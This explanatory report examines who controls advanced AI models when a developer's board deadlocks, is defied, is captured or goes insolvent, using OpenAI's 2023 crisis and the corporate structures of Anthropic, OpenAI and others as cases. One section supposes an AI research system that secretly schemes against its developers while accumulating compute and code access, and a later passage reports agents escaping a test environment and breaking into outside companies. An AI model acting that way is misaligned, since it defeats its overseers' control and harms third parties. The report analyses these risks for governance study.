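# Who controls advanced AI when a developer's governance fails

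## What it means for a developer's governance to fail

A handful of companies, usually called developers, build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A developer trains large models, runs them on computers it owns or rents, and sells access to businesses and the public. As in any company, certain people have the legal right to direct it. Usually they sit on a board, which may answer to shareholders, a trust or a founder with most of the votes. Governance fails when these people can no longer direct the developer, or when they use their power for a purpose other than the one it was given for.

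A developer's models can keep running when its governance fails. If the board deadlocks on a Friday, the company's chatbot will still answer questions all weekend. Whoever makes decisions about the model then may have no board resolution behind them, only a copy of the model file, a contract to supply the computers, or the engineers' trust.

### From the chip to the user

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name data, algorithms and computing power ("compute") as the three technical inputs to AI. The algorithms are the source code that sets the model's design and training method. During training, vast amounts of data, much of it from the internet, run through the model while a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it until the output improves. The trained model consists of these numbers, called weights, which are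 stored in a very large file that people can copy, move or steal like any other.

Anyone with the weights and enough of the right computers can run the model, which means giving it a question and computing the answer. Many copies can run at once from one set of weights. Training takes more compute than any other step in a model's development. After the first long training run, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a shorter time, and they may do so again months later.

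The physical chain begins with AI chips, which a few firms design and a few others manufacture, using machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The chips go into data centres, buildings that hold thousands of them in one network and draw large amounts of power. Some data centres belong to developers, and others belong to cloud providers, firms that rent out computing capacity. A developer that rents is therefore training and running its models on another company's premises. Customers get access either directly from the developer or through a cloud provider that sells access to a copy of the model on its own machines. A customer may be a person typing into a chatbot or a company that has put the model inside its own product, and that product's users may not know whose model it is.

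Hardware is easier to control in a dispute than model weights. A chip sits in a particular building, and its owner can switch it off or refuse to sell it. Sastry and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and that one person's use of them leaves no less for others. They argue that governments can regulate AI through compute because it is detectable, measurable and possible to withhold, and because so few firms make it. The same physical properties let a supplier withhold compute from a customer who has not paid. But once a second party has copied the weights, their legal owner cannot be sure of getting them back.

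### Authority and control

Formal authority is the legal right to decide. Effective control is the practical ability to carry out a decision on the model itself. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, 2026) uses a narrower notion, that of a person able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it. In a company that works, formal authority and effective control go together, so nobody has reason to distinguish them. The board decides, the chief executive passes the decision down, and an engineer types the command, though the engineer could always type a different one.

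Effective control is easier to reason about as four abilities, because each has different requirements.

| Ability | What it takes | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| To run the model | The weights and enough compute | The developer; a cloud provider with a hosted copy; anyone at all, if the weights are public |
| To stop it | Power over the machines, their software or their electricity | The developer's engineers; whoever operates the data centre |
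| To change it | The weights, compute for training, and people who know how; for lighter changes, only access to the instructions and filters around the model | The developer |
| To admit or exclude users | The accounts and digital keys through which requests arrive | The developer, or the firm that resells access |

Suppose a developer keeps its model's weights secret but licenses a hosted copy to a cloud provider, which sells access to a bank. If the developer's whole board resigns, the bank's staff notice nothing. The provider can keep its copy running, switch it off, or close the bank's account, but it has no licence to retrain the model and perhaps no employees who could. The developer's engineers can retrain it, but the new version reaches the bank only if the provider installs it. The shareholders have the right to elect new directors but cannot operate these systems themselves.

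Who can run or stop a model depends partly on how many copies exist. If two parties each hold a copy, either can run the model, but neither can stop it alone because every copy would have to be stopped. If the only copy sits in one rented data centre, the engineers, the landlord and the electricity company can each stop it, but none of them can keep it running without the others. A party can therefore have one ability and lack another, so a claim that somebody "controls" a model is unclear unless it specifies which ability is meant.

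### Five kinds of failure

Deadlock is the simplest kind of failure. The people entitled to decide cannot reach a decision, because the board divides evenly or because two bodies each have a veto and use it. Employees keep following their last instructions, which may be harmless for quite some time if the work is routine. Deadlock becomes dangerous when a new decision arises that only the deadlocked body may make, such as whether to release a more capable model or withdraw one that has begun to misbehave.

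Governance can fail through defiance, when the board makes a decision and the people who would have to carry it out refuse. OpenAI's board faced something close to this in November 2023, when it dismissed its chief executive and reinstated him within days. A defied board keeps its formal authority. The board is not necessarily in the right, since employees who refuse an unlawful or reckless order are also defying it, and they may be the last people in the company still serving its stated purpose.

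Capture occurs when a person or faction takes control of the developer's decision-making bodies and uses them for private ends. Authority and control stay in the same hands, and the developer can look well run from outside, because the resolutions are valid and the staff obey. People are least likely to agree about this kind of failure, because the captor's supporters will call it leadership. Identifying it requires some statement of what the power was for.

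In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that the most advanced AI systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them, and that some may never be released. This internal deployment gives certain employees access to systems closed to the public, and the internal version may have fewer safeguards than the one on sale. A group that captured such a company would have a capability that outsiders could neither use nor assess. Stix and colleagues treat this unseen build-up of power as one of two main threats from internal deployment and fear that it could disrupt democratic institutions. They reach this scenario by argument, and they concede that outsiders know very little about how companies use their own systems.

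Insolvency, where the company cannot pay its debts, differs from the other kinds of failure because there is established law for handling it. Depending on the country and the procedure, power over the company's assets shifts towards creditors, a court or a court-appointed official, so it is usually clear who may decide. But the person with the new authority may have no experience with data centres, and a running model costs money every hour. An administrator of a bankrupt furniture maker can lock the warehouse and take a month to think, but if a large model runs on rented machines, the supplier may not wait that long for payment.

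The remaining kind of failure is the developer losing control of its own AI systems, the other main threat that Stix and colleagues describe. A developer might set an AI system to work on AI research, the scarcest and most expensive labour it has. Unknown to the staff, the system is scheming, which in this literature means pursuing goals at odds with its developers' while strategically concealing this. The work requires access to compute and to the code of future models, so the system accumulates both. It may also be helping to build its successor, or even standing in for the researchers whose job is to test it. The developer could lose effective control even if the board stayed united and honest, the staff stayed loyal, and every order was passed down and followed by a satisfactory report.

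One of these kinds of failure can lead to another. For example, a faction might capture the board, and then the engineers defy it, customers leave and the money runs out. The kinds are still worth separating because they need different remedies. A casting vote can end a deadlock on the board, but it won't make employees follow the board's decisions.

### Why a vacuum does not last

A power vacuum is a period in which no party has both formal authority and effective control. By this definition, capture produces no vacuum, because the faction has both the votes and control of the machines. Defiance produces one immediately, because one party has the authority and another has the control. Deadlock produces one more slowly, as fewer of the staff's existing instructions fit the circumstances.

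While a model is running, someone has to keep making decisions about it, and these fall to whoever is closest to the problem. Someone has to approve the compute bill and tell a large customer whether the service will exist next quarter. An engineer has to patch a security flaw or leave it, and the cloud provider has to extend credit or cut capacity. They each decide a small part of what happens to the model, and after a few weeks their choices together govern it, even if none of them wanted power over the company.

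Others will want the power for its own sake. The model earns revenue, rivals would like the weights and the people who made them, and a government may fear the consequences if someone else takes control first. If Stix and colleagues are right that automated research lets the leading company pull further ahead, control also becomes more valuable during the dispute, and parties lose more by waiting. This argument rests on incentives. Most of the recorded disputes concern developers that still functioned, so they can show how a particular party uses its leverage but not how long a real vacuum would last.

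### What 272 experts made of the risk

"Governance failure" also has a broader meaning in the study of AI risk, and the best-known figures use that meaning. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. One was governance failure, which they defined as regulation and oversight too weak to keep pace with AI development. This is a failure of society's governance of AI as a whole, and the collapse of one company's board would be at most a small part of it. The experts were not asked to estimate how likely such a collapse is.

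The researchers used the Delphi method, a repeated anonymous survey in which participants see one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own. From September to November 2025, 214 people completed all three rounds. The study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists among the participants risk practitioners from financial services and specialists from the British and Korean AI safety institutes. Only nine participants worked at a frontier AI company, so few had inside knowledge of how a developer runs.

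Experts rated the severity of only those risks on which they claimed expertise, and 155 rated governance failure. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm of another kind, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The ratings covered the five years to late 2030.

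Saeri and colleagues report a 14 to 17 percent chance of catastrophic harm for two risks, governance failure and "competitive dynamics", their name for an AI race. The figure for the race is 16.6 percent, so the figure for governance failure is presumably close to 14. Both assume business as usual, in which companies and governments keep up their present practices and add no new measures against AI risks. In a second scenario, with practical and affordable measures, all 24 risks stay at 5 percent or above, and five stay above 10. Governance failure is not one of those five, so its figure falls to between 5 and 10 percent.

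These figures are averages of opinion and should not carry much weight as forecasts. The researchers acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The risks also overlap. One expert gave governance failure a 40 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual, reasoning that it causes other harms, especially racing and unsafe deployment, which are listed as separate risks.

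The panel rated each party from 1 to 5 on its vulnerability to AI risks and its responsibility for dealing with them. Developers of general-purpose models had median responsibility scores of 4 to 5 across nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Developers' vulnerability was typically 3 to 4. Users scored 4 to 5 for vulnerability and, in the main results, no more than moderate for responsibility. Infrastructure providers, which include suppliers of compute, cloud capacity and data, had a median vulnerability of 2 for most risks. Saeri and colleagues describe these providers' responsibility inconsistently, as comparatively low in one passage and as moderate to high across many risks in another.

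Unlike others on the panel, one expert rated the infrastructure providers highly vulnerable, writing that so many AI companies depend on a few very large cloud providers that a breakdown of governance could spread through several of them at once.

The responsibility score does not separate authority from control, because it combines three things in one number: whether a party ought to act, whether it is able to, and how far it causes the harm. A low score for a cloud provider could therefore mean that the experts thought it should not interfere, or that they thought it could do little. The two readings lead to opposite expectations once a developer stops functioning, because a provider that hosts the model can stop it whether or not anyone considers that its job. Saeri and colleagues also doubt that developers and governments, the two groups with the highest scores, would make up for each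 other's failures. Competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage and gives them reason to press governments for weaker rules, so both groups could weaken at the same time.

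## How OpenAI's board lost control in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors had the legal right to do so and kept that right throughout. By the following Tuesday night Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving. It is the only recorded case in which a leading developer's board used its full legal power and lost. OpenAI kept working, with its staff on the payroll and its computers running. The case shows how employees and a supplier can overrule a board, but it provides little evidence about a developer with nobody left to bargain with.

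Much of the detail comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left in 2018, claimed that they had betrayed the charity he had given money to. Most of the main figures testified under oath for the trial, which was held in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman on 18 May after deliberating for less than two hours, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk's claims concerned charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman deserved to be dismissed.

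### OpenAI's structure at the time

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most mental work, to benefit everyone, and they did not want one large technology company to own it. The research soon cost far more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making company under the nonprofit and capped what investors could earn from it. The nonprofit's board governed both until OpenAI reorganised in 2025.

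OpenAI's six directors owed their first duty to humanity, and investors could not vote them out (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission from anyone*). Three of them worked at the company. They were Altman; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, head of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University.

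Microsoft had committed about $13 billion since 2019 and had no seat on the board. But OpenAI trained and ran all its models in Microsoft's data centres, and chips were so scarce that it could not easily have moved elsewhere (Kahn, 2023, *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*). Microsoft had also reportedly paid only a fraction of the promised cash.

Microsoft did have one formal power, an effective veto over certain "Major Decisions", including a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure. The technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit and found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 on the terms of the first investment. Under those terms, such decisions needed the consent of investors who had put in most of the money, and Microsoft had put in 85 percent. Only the board could choose the chief executive.

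### From Friday to Tuesday

The directors prepared before they removed Altman. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about the removal for at least a year and that, at the board's request, he had gathered evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged Altman dishonesty* (2026). He compiled a 52-page document and discussed the removal at length with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

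On Thursday evening the directors told Murati that she would be interim chief executive, giving her less than a day to prepare. According to GeekWire's timeline, on Friday she called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. The directors spoke to Altman at noon Pacific time and published the news at once. In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board, gave no example, and predicted a seamless transition.

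The board also announced that Brockman would step down as chair but stay on as president. He resigned within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, resigned the same evening, along with a handful of other researchers, and many more employees wrote to Altman and Brockman promising to follow. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that directors heard reports that the two men were calling staff to say there had been an "evil coup", so her evidence about the calls is second-hand.

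By Saturday Altman was negotiating his return, while Microsoft was preparing an alternative for him. Within hours its lawyers drew up a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and at 8:25 that evening Nadella texted Altman that the papers could be filed on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that taking in the OpenAI team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they had not yet received.

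On Sunday Murati was trying to bring Altman and Brockman back in different roles, according to a Bloomberg report that Confino cites. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

On Monday, more than 700 of roughly 750 employees signed a letter saying they would leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Sutskever apologised that morning for his part in Altman's dismissal and also signed the letter.

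The remaining directors also met Anthropic, a rival developer founded by former OpenAI researchers, to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. According to Sutskever's account in Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Anthropic at first showed "excitement". Sutskever did not like the idea, and the merger never happened.

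Negotiators spent Tuesday haggling over who would sit on the next board, and that night OpenAI announced a settlement. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director. D'Angelo stayed, and two newcomers joined him: Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Under the terms, Altman also had to accept an internal investigation into his conduct before the dismissal, according to *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023).

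### What each party could do

The directors could keep hiring and dismissing chief executives, and OpenAI's charter even let them halt its work on AGI, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. But they could not easily bring in a new owner. A merger with Anthropic needed Microsoft's consent if the 2019 terms still applied. They probably did, since a Microsoft executive later testified that the same rights covered OpenAI's reorganisation in 2025. Microsoft had little reason to give its partner to a competitor.

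The employees could leave, but apart from the few who resigned on Friday, they only threatened to. Many also had a financial stake in the outcome, because investors were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. A collapse of the company would have ended that sale.

The other investors used the same sale to put pressure on the staff. They had no leverage over the board because they had no vote and had given OpenAI little money directly, but Kahn reported that they were threatening to withdraw from the purchase. That threat gave employees who expected to become rich from the sale a reason to demand Altman's return, whatever they thought of him.

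Microsoft had the most drastic option. On the Sunday, the journalist Kahn wrote that Nadella could threaten to cut off computing power and withhold the next payment, and could do serious damage before OpenAI's lawyers got to court. GeekWire's account of the texts and depositions includes no such threat, and carrying it out would have hurt Microsoft too. GeekWire reported from the trial that Nadella testified his company had taken on "a massive dependency" on OpenAI for its core technology. He offered jobs instead, which gave every employee a safe place to go and left the service running. He said he would have preferred not to hire them, but that losing them to a competitor would have been worse.

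Business customers could take their work to another developer. A week after the settlement, Meyer (2023) judged in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals* that the turmoil favoured competitors, though this is a commentator's opinion rather than a count of lost contracts. In Courthouse News' account of his testimony, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*, Nadella mentions customers only as people Microsoft had to reassure that the service would continue.

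### Why the directors gave in

From Friday to Tuesday the directors had formal authority, but the staff would not accept their choice of leader. By the definition used earlier, this was a short power vacuum. None of these accounts describes anyone stopping, copying or altering a model. The staff's effective control over the models mattered because they could withdraw the skill needed to run and improve them.

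The directors could have refused to resign, but they would then have governed a company with Shear in charge, a few dozen employees and a very large computing bill. Most of the research staff would have been at Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's founders had chosen a nonprofit to keep one big technology company from controlling AGI, but a board that held out in the name of the mission might have given Microsoft that control.

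Sutskever testified that he changed his mind to save the company: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. He still did not trust Altman, and in 2026 he stood by the substance of his complaints. The three other directors could have outvoted him, but he had assembled the case against Altman and was now publicly asking for Altman's return.

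The directors' legal power still gave them some leverage in the bargaining. No outsider could remove them, so the settlement needed their agreement, and they won concessions in return. Altman lost his board seat and accepted an investigation overseen by people he did not fully trust. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned him by text that his future would depend on Summers, whom Smith thought clever but unpredictable. Altman took the deal anyway because, he wrote, he wanted to save the company.

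### Money and compute, or a badly prepared board?

During the crisis, Kahn concluded that OpenAI had in effect handed control to Microsoft in 2019, when it turned to a single company for most of its cash and computing power. On this reading, the board would have lost however well it had behaved. Platformer similarly argued that Altman was too popular for the directors to beat, even if they had explained themselves well.

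Microsoft's part in choosing the new directors is the best evidence of how much influence its investment gave it, but accounts of that part differ. In the texts of 21 November, Altman asked Nadella and Scott about specific candidates. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board, and GeekWire calls this "a shadow veto".

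Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored his advice. Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 candidates, none of whom got a seat at first, according to The American Bazaar. Nadella said Microsoft could have done nothing about that. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he had suggested, joined the board in March 2024.

Each account serves one side of the lawsuit. Musk's lawyers selected the exhibits to support their case against Microsoft, and Nadella was speaking for Microsoft, a defendant. The later record doesn't settle how much control Microsoft had either. Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024) reports that Microsoft got a non-voting observer's seat after the crisis and gave it up in July 2024. I would not expect a company with full control to settle for an observer's seat, but an ordinary supplier would not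 be asked to approve the directors.

Plenty of evidence supports the other reading, that the board failed because it prepared poorly and explained itself badly. The directors had a 52-page document but published only one vague sentence. OpenAI's largest investor heard of the decision minutes beforehand, and Nadella testified that he never got a clear answer from the directors about their reasons.

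Others then offered explanations, which Platformer collected. Sutskever told staff that the removal was necessary to make sure AGI benefits humanity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, ruled out misconduct and any problem with safety or finances, and blamed a breakdown in communication. Shear also denied that the cause was a disagreement about safety. Together, these explanations gave employees no good reason to side with the board.

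A fuller account came from sworn testimony two and a half years later. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause, Fortune (2026) reported. McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. Both had learned of ChatGPT's 2022 release from social media. Murati said Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (2026). Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

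Murati's evidence is the most useful for judging how well the board prepared. The board chose her, a senior manager who shared some of its complaints about Altman, as interim chief executive, but within two days she was working to bring him back. If she and Sutskever had explained those complaints to the staff on Friday afternoon, some of the 700 employees who threatened to leave might have hesitated. But the directors had a reason to keep their plan secret, because anyone they consulted in advance might have warned Altman and given him more time to organise.

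The order of events helps separate the effects of the board's poor preparation from those of Microsoft's money. Some researchers resigned on Friday night and others promised to, two days before Microsoft's public offer of jobs, so the offer cannot explain how the revolt began. But the letter with more than 700 names came the morning after the offer, when signing had become much less risky. Poor preparation left the board without allies at the start, and Microsoft's money then made it impossible to wait for the staff to calm down. A better-prepared board might have kept more of the staff through the weekend. It is more doubtful that it could have held out against an employer ready to spend $25 billion on them, and one case cannot settle the question.

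### Whether staff still have this power

The employees' threat to quit in 2023 worked under unusual conditions. Nearly all of them joined in, they had a single demand, the four directors they addressed could grant it, and a rich employer was ready to hire them. An employee who resigns alone has much less power. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. At the end of 2024, the company told her that it was dissolving her team. She resigned, but the company had already made its decision, and her departure gave her no leverage to change it.

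In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, an episode described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, on 28 July, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately pacing that research, according to the text reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

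The list grew quickly. A copy saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 on 2 August. Pachocki, who had quit over Altman's dismissal in 2023, signed as OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever also signed, from the company he founded after leaving OpenAI.

More people signed the statement than signed the 2023 letter, but it applied much less pressure. As The Decoder noted, it doesn't call for a stop or a pause. It also contains no threat to resign. The signatories were not clearly opposing their employers, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed and OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company. Because the demand is addressed to a government and management shares it, it cannot show whether employees could still force management to act against its wishes.

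Few later events can be confidently traced to the statement. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the leading developers to work together on pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). They cited the danger of models acting beyond their developers' control, but they could have learned about that from the news rather than from the statement.

Another letter from 2026 comes closer to a real test, because its signatories wanted something their employers might refuse. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Both companies were reportedly in talks to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI*. So the letter had at least not stopped the two companies from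 negotiating.

Employees who want slower development would also find it harder to use the threat of resignation than those who wanted Altman back. In 2023 the staff could have continued the same work under Altman at Microsoft. People who leave because their company is moving too fast will mostly get offers from its competitors, and if they accept, they speed up the work there. "Pacing the Frontier" describes the same problem for whole companies, each under pressure not to slow down alone.

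A mass exit has also become more expensive. Microsoft's $25 billion came to about $33 million for each of 750 people. OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion in the planned share sale of 2023 to $500 billion in October 2025. If the staff's holdings grew in proportion, matching them would have cost more than $140 billion by then, and few employers could pay that. A revolt like that of 2023 would therefore need a much richer employer to take in the staff, or staff willing to give up very large holdings. For now a developer still needs its researchers, but the threat of leaving will weaken further if AI systems learn to do their work.

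## Who inherits legal control: trustees, shareholders, courts and creditors

OpenAI's crisis ended within five days because the departing directors helped choose their successors. If a board has no directors left or stays evenly split, company law determines who may choose the next one. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, so most of the default rules come from Delaware's General Corporation Law.

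If some directors remain, they can normally fill the empty seats the same day. If none remain, any officer or shareholder may call a meeting to elect a board, or ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, to order an election. A party with most of the votes can often skip the meeting and elect a new board by written consent, which can take only hours. Otherwise shareholders must get at least ten days' notice of a meeting, and a large listed company usually needs several weeks to send out its papers and count the votes.

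The Court of Chancery also decides which group is the legitimate board when two groups claim to be. If a deadlock threatens the business with irreparable harm and the shareholders can't break it, the court can appoint a custodian, an outsider who temporarily takes over the board's powers. An urgent case can reach a judge in days, and the judge can forbid both sides from selling or deleting anything while the case is pending.

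How soon a new board arrives therefore depends mostly on whether somebody already has the votes. The leading developers have arranged this differently.

| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who chooses if that person or group is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of the seven; the co-founders' vote normally settles the other three | The remaining trustees pick new trustees; ordinary shareholders take over the founders' three seats |
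| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The foundation's remaining directors pick new ones |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, whose shares carry most of the votes | His heirs, if the shares keep their extra votes; otherwise the shareholders at large |
| Google (owned by Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, in the same way | As at Meta |
| xAI (owned by SpaceX) | Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX | Whoever takes over his votes |

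### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares that outweigh the Class A shares but don't give their owners any of the profits.

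The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as a body of five members with no financial interest in the company. Its members elect and remove a majority of the board, or four of seven directors according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Class F share belongs to a company set up by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, and issuing more Class A shares doesn't dilute that percentage.

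Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees do not run Anthropic or set its strategy. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They would have to install directors willing to dismiss him, and those directors would then need the staff to accept the decision. OpenAI's board failed to win that acceptance in 2023. The trust has not always used its powers quickly. Before the listing, a post called *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* criticized it for leaving a departed director's seat empty.

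Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A holders' votes, subject to a quorum, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a secondary account of the final prospectus. Ordinary shareholders would then decide. The founders would still have some influence, since their holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options.

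The founders would lose their power slowly if they died or left. Libnanews reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. The whole process takes almost 18 months. The trust keeps its right to appoint directors, and the Class A holders elect the rest. From then on, only about a third of the board would come up for election each year, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Companies once favoured this arrangement because it slows down hostile takeovers, but it would also slow down shareholders trying to replace directors who had failed.

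It is harder to establish who can overrule the trust, because the terms have changed. Lawyers who had worked on it explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could override the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time. According to a Harvard Law paper that Fortune (2026) reported on in June, Anthropic's structure is a better model than OpenAI's, but a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement altogether.

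The listing introduced the founders' 50.1 percent and Class E, employee shares that carry votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If he is right, the staff have a legal say in a decision that OpenAI's staff could influence in 2023 only by threatening to leave. The trust would then be weakest in a crisis like OpenAI's, with founders and staff united against the directors the trust had chosen.

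The Class T share might also end up with someone who doesn't care about Anthropic's mission. The Standard reports that the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This offers some protection, but the new owner would choose the directors who interpret those provisions.

### OpenAI's foundation and two attorneys general

OpenAI's structure has fewer parts. In October 2025 its business became a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, which means its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. But only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.

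OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California before it could reorganise. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and supervises charities on the public's behalf, because a charity has no owners to do it. Both officials could have gone to court to stop the reorganisation, and OpenAI gave them undertakings in return for their consent. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published the undertakings she received. Under them, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. OpenAI must also give Jennings advance notice of significant changes in governance.

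These undertakings help less if the foundation breaks down. At the time of the reorganisation, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two of the foundation's directors would not sit on the company's board. A mass resignation or a scandal could still empty most of both boards at once. The foundation has no shareholders to elect replacements, so if no director remained, an attorney general would probably have to ask a court to appoint some. Until the court did so, nobody could use the foundation's power over the company.

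OpenAI can also try to renegotiate its 2025 agreement with the attorneys general. When Anthropic announced its confidential draft filing on 1 June 2026, OpenAI was expected to go public as well. One person whom Fortune interviewed said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes to the agreement, should its structure make it hard to sell shares at a good price. This is speculation, and the two elected officials could refuse, but OpenAI's promises last only as long as they or their successors insist on them.

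### Founders with most of the votes

At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, founders keep control through shares with extra votes, and no trust or foundation chooses the directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces part of Anthropic's design to this tradition. A founder with this control can quickly end a boardroom deadlock. He could also soon replace a board that tried to dismiss him, so a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023 is unlikely to last more than a day.

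Nobody inside the company can lawfully remove a controlling founder who misuses that control. Minority shareholders can sue over particular decisions, and regulators can punish unlawful ones, but the founder still elects the board. If he dies or becomes incapacitated, control may depend on an executor or guardian. Depending on the company's charter, the shares may also lose their extra votes when they change hands, leaving the company with no controlling shareholder. Anthropic's founders avoided part of this problem by pooling their power, so losing one founder removes only one vote in seven.

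xAI and Google's AI business each also has a parent company that can replace its managers without an election or a court, and that has its own money and staff to keep the models running. A failure inside the AI business would therefore be much easier to repair than a failure of the parent's own board.

### Who may enforce a mission

Musk's lawsuit tested whether a donor can enforce a charity's purpose, which is usually the job of attorneys general. Donors generally cannot sue a charity over how it uses their gifts unless they attached terms or have some other special interest. The court let Musk put his claim of a charitable trust to a jury, but he lost. His defeat gives later donors little encouragement, though a jury's verdict sets no precedent and a donor with clear written terms could still try. In practice, the two attorneys general's offices that accepted OpenAI's reorganisation remain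 responsible for enforcing its charitable purpose.

In a Delaware public benefit corporation, stockholders may sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose if together they own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives Anthropic's closing share price on 20 November as $88.91. At that price, about 22,500 shares would have been enough to sue. Winning would be far harder, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision with no personal interest in it, and the requirement to "balance" leaves them plenty of discretion.

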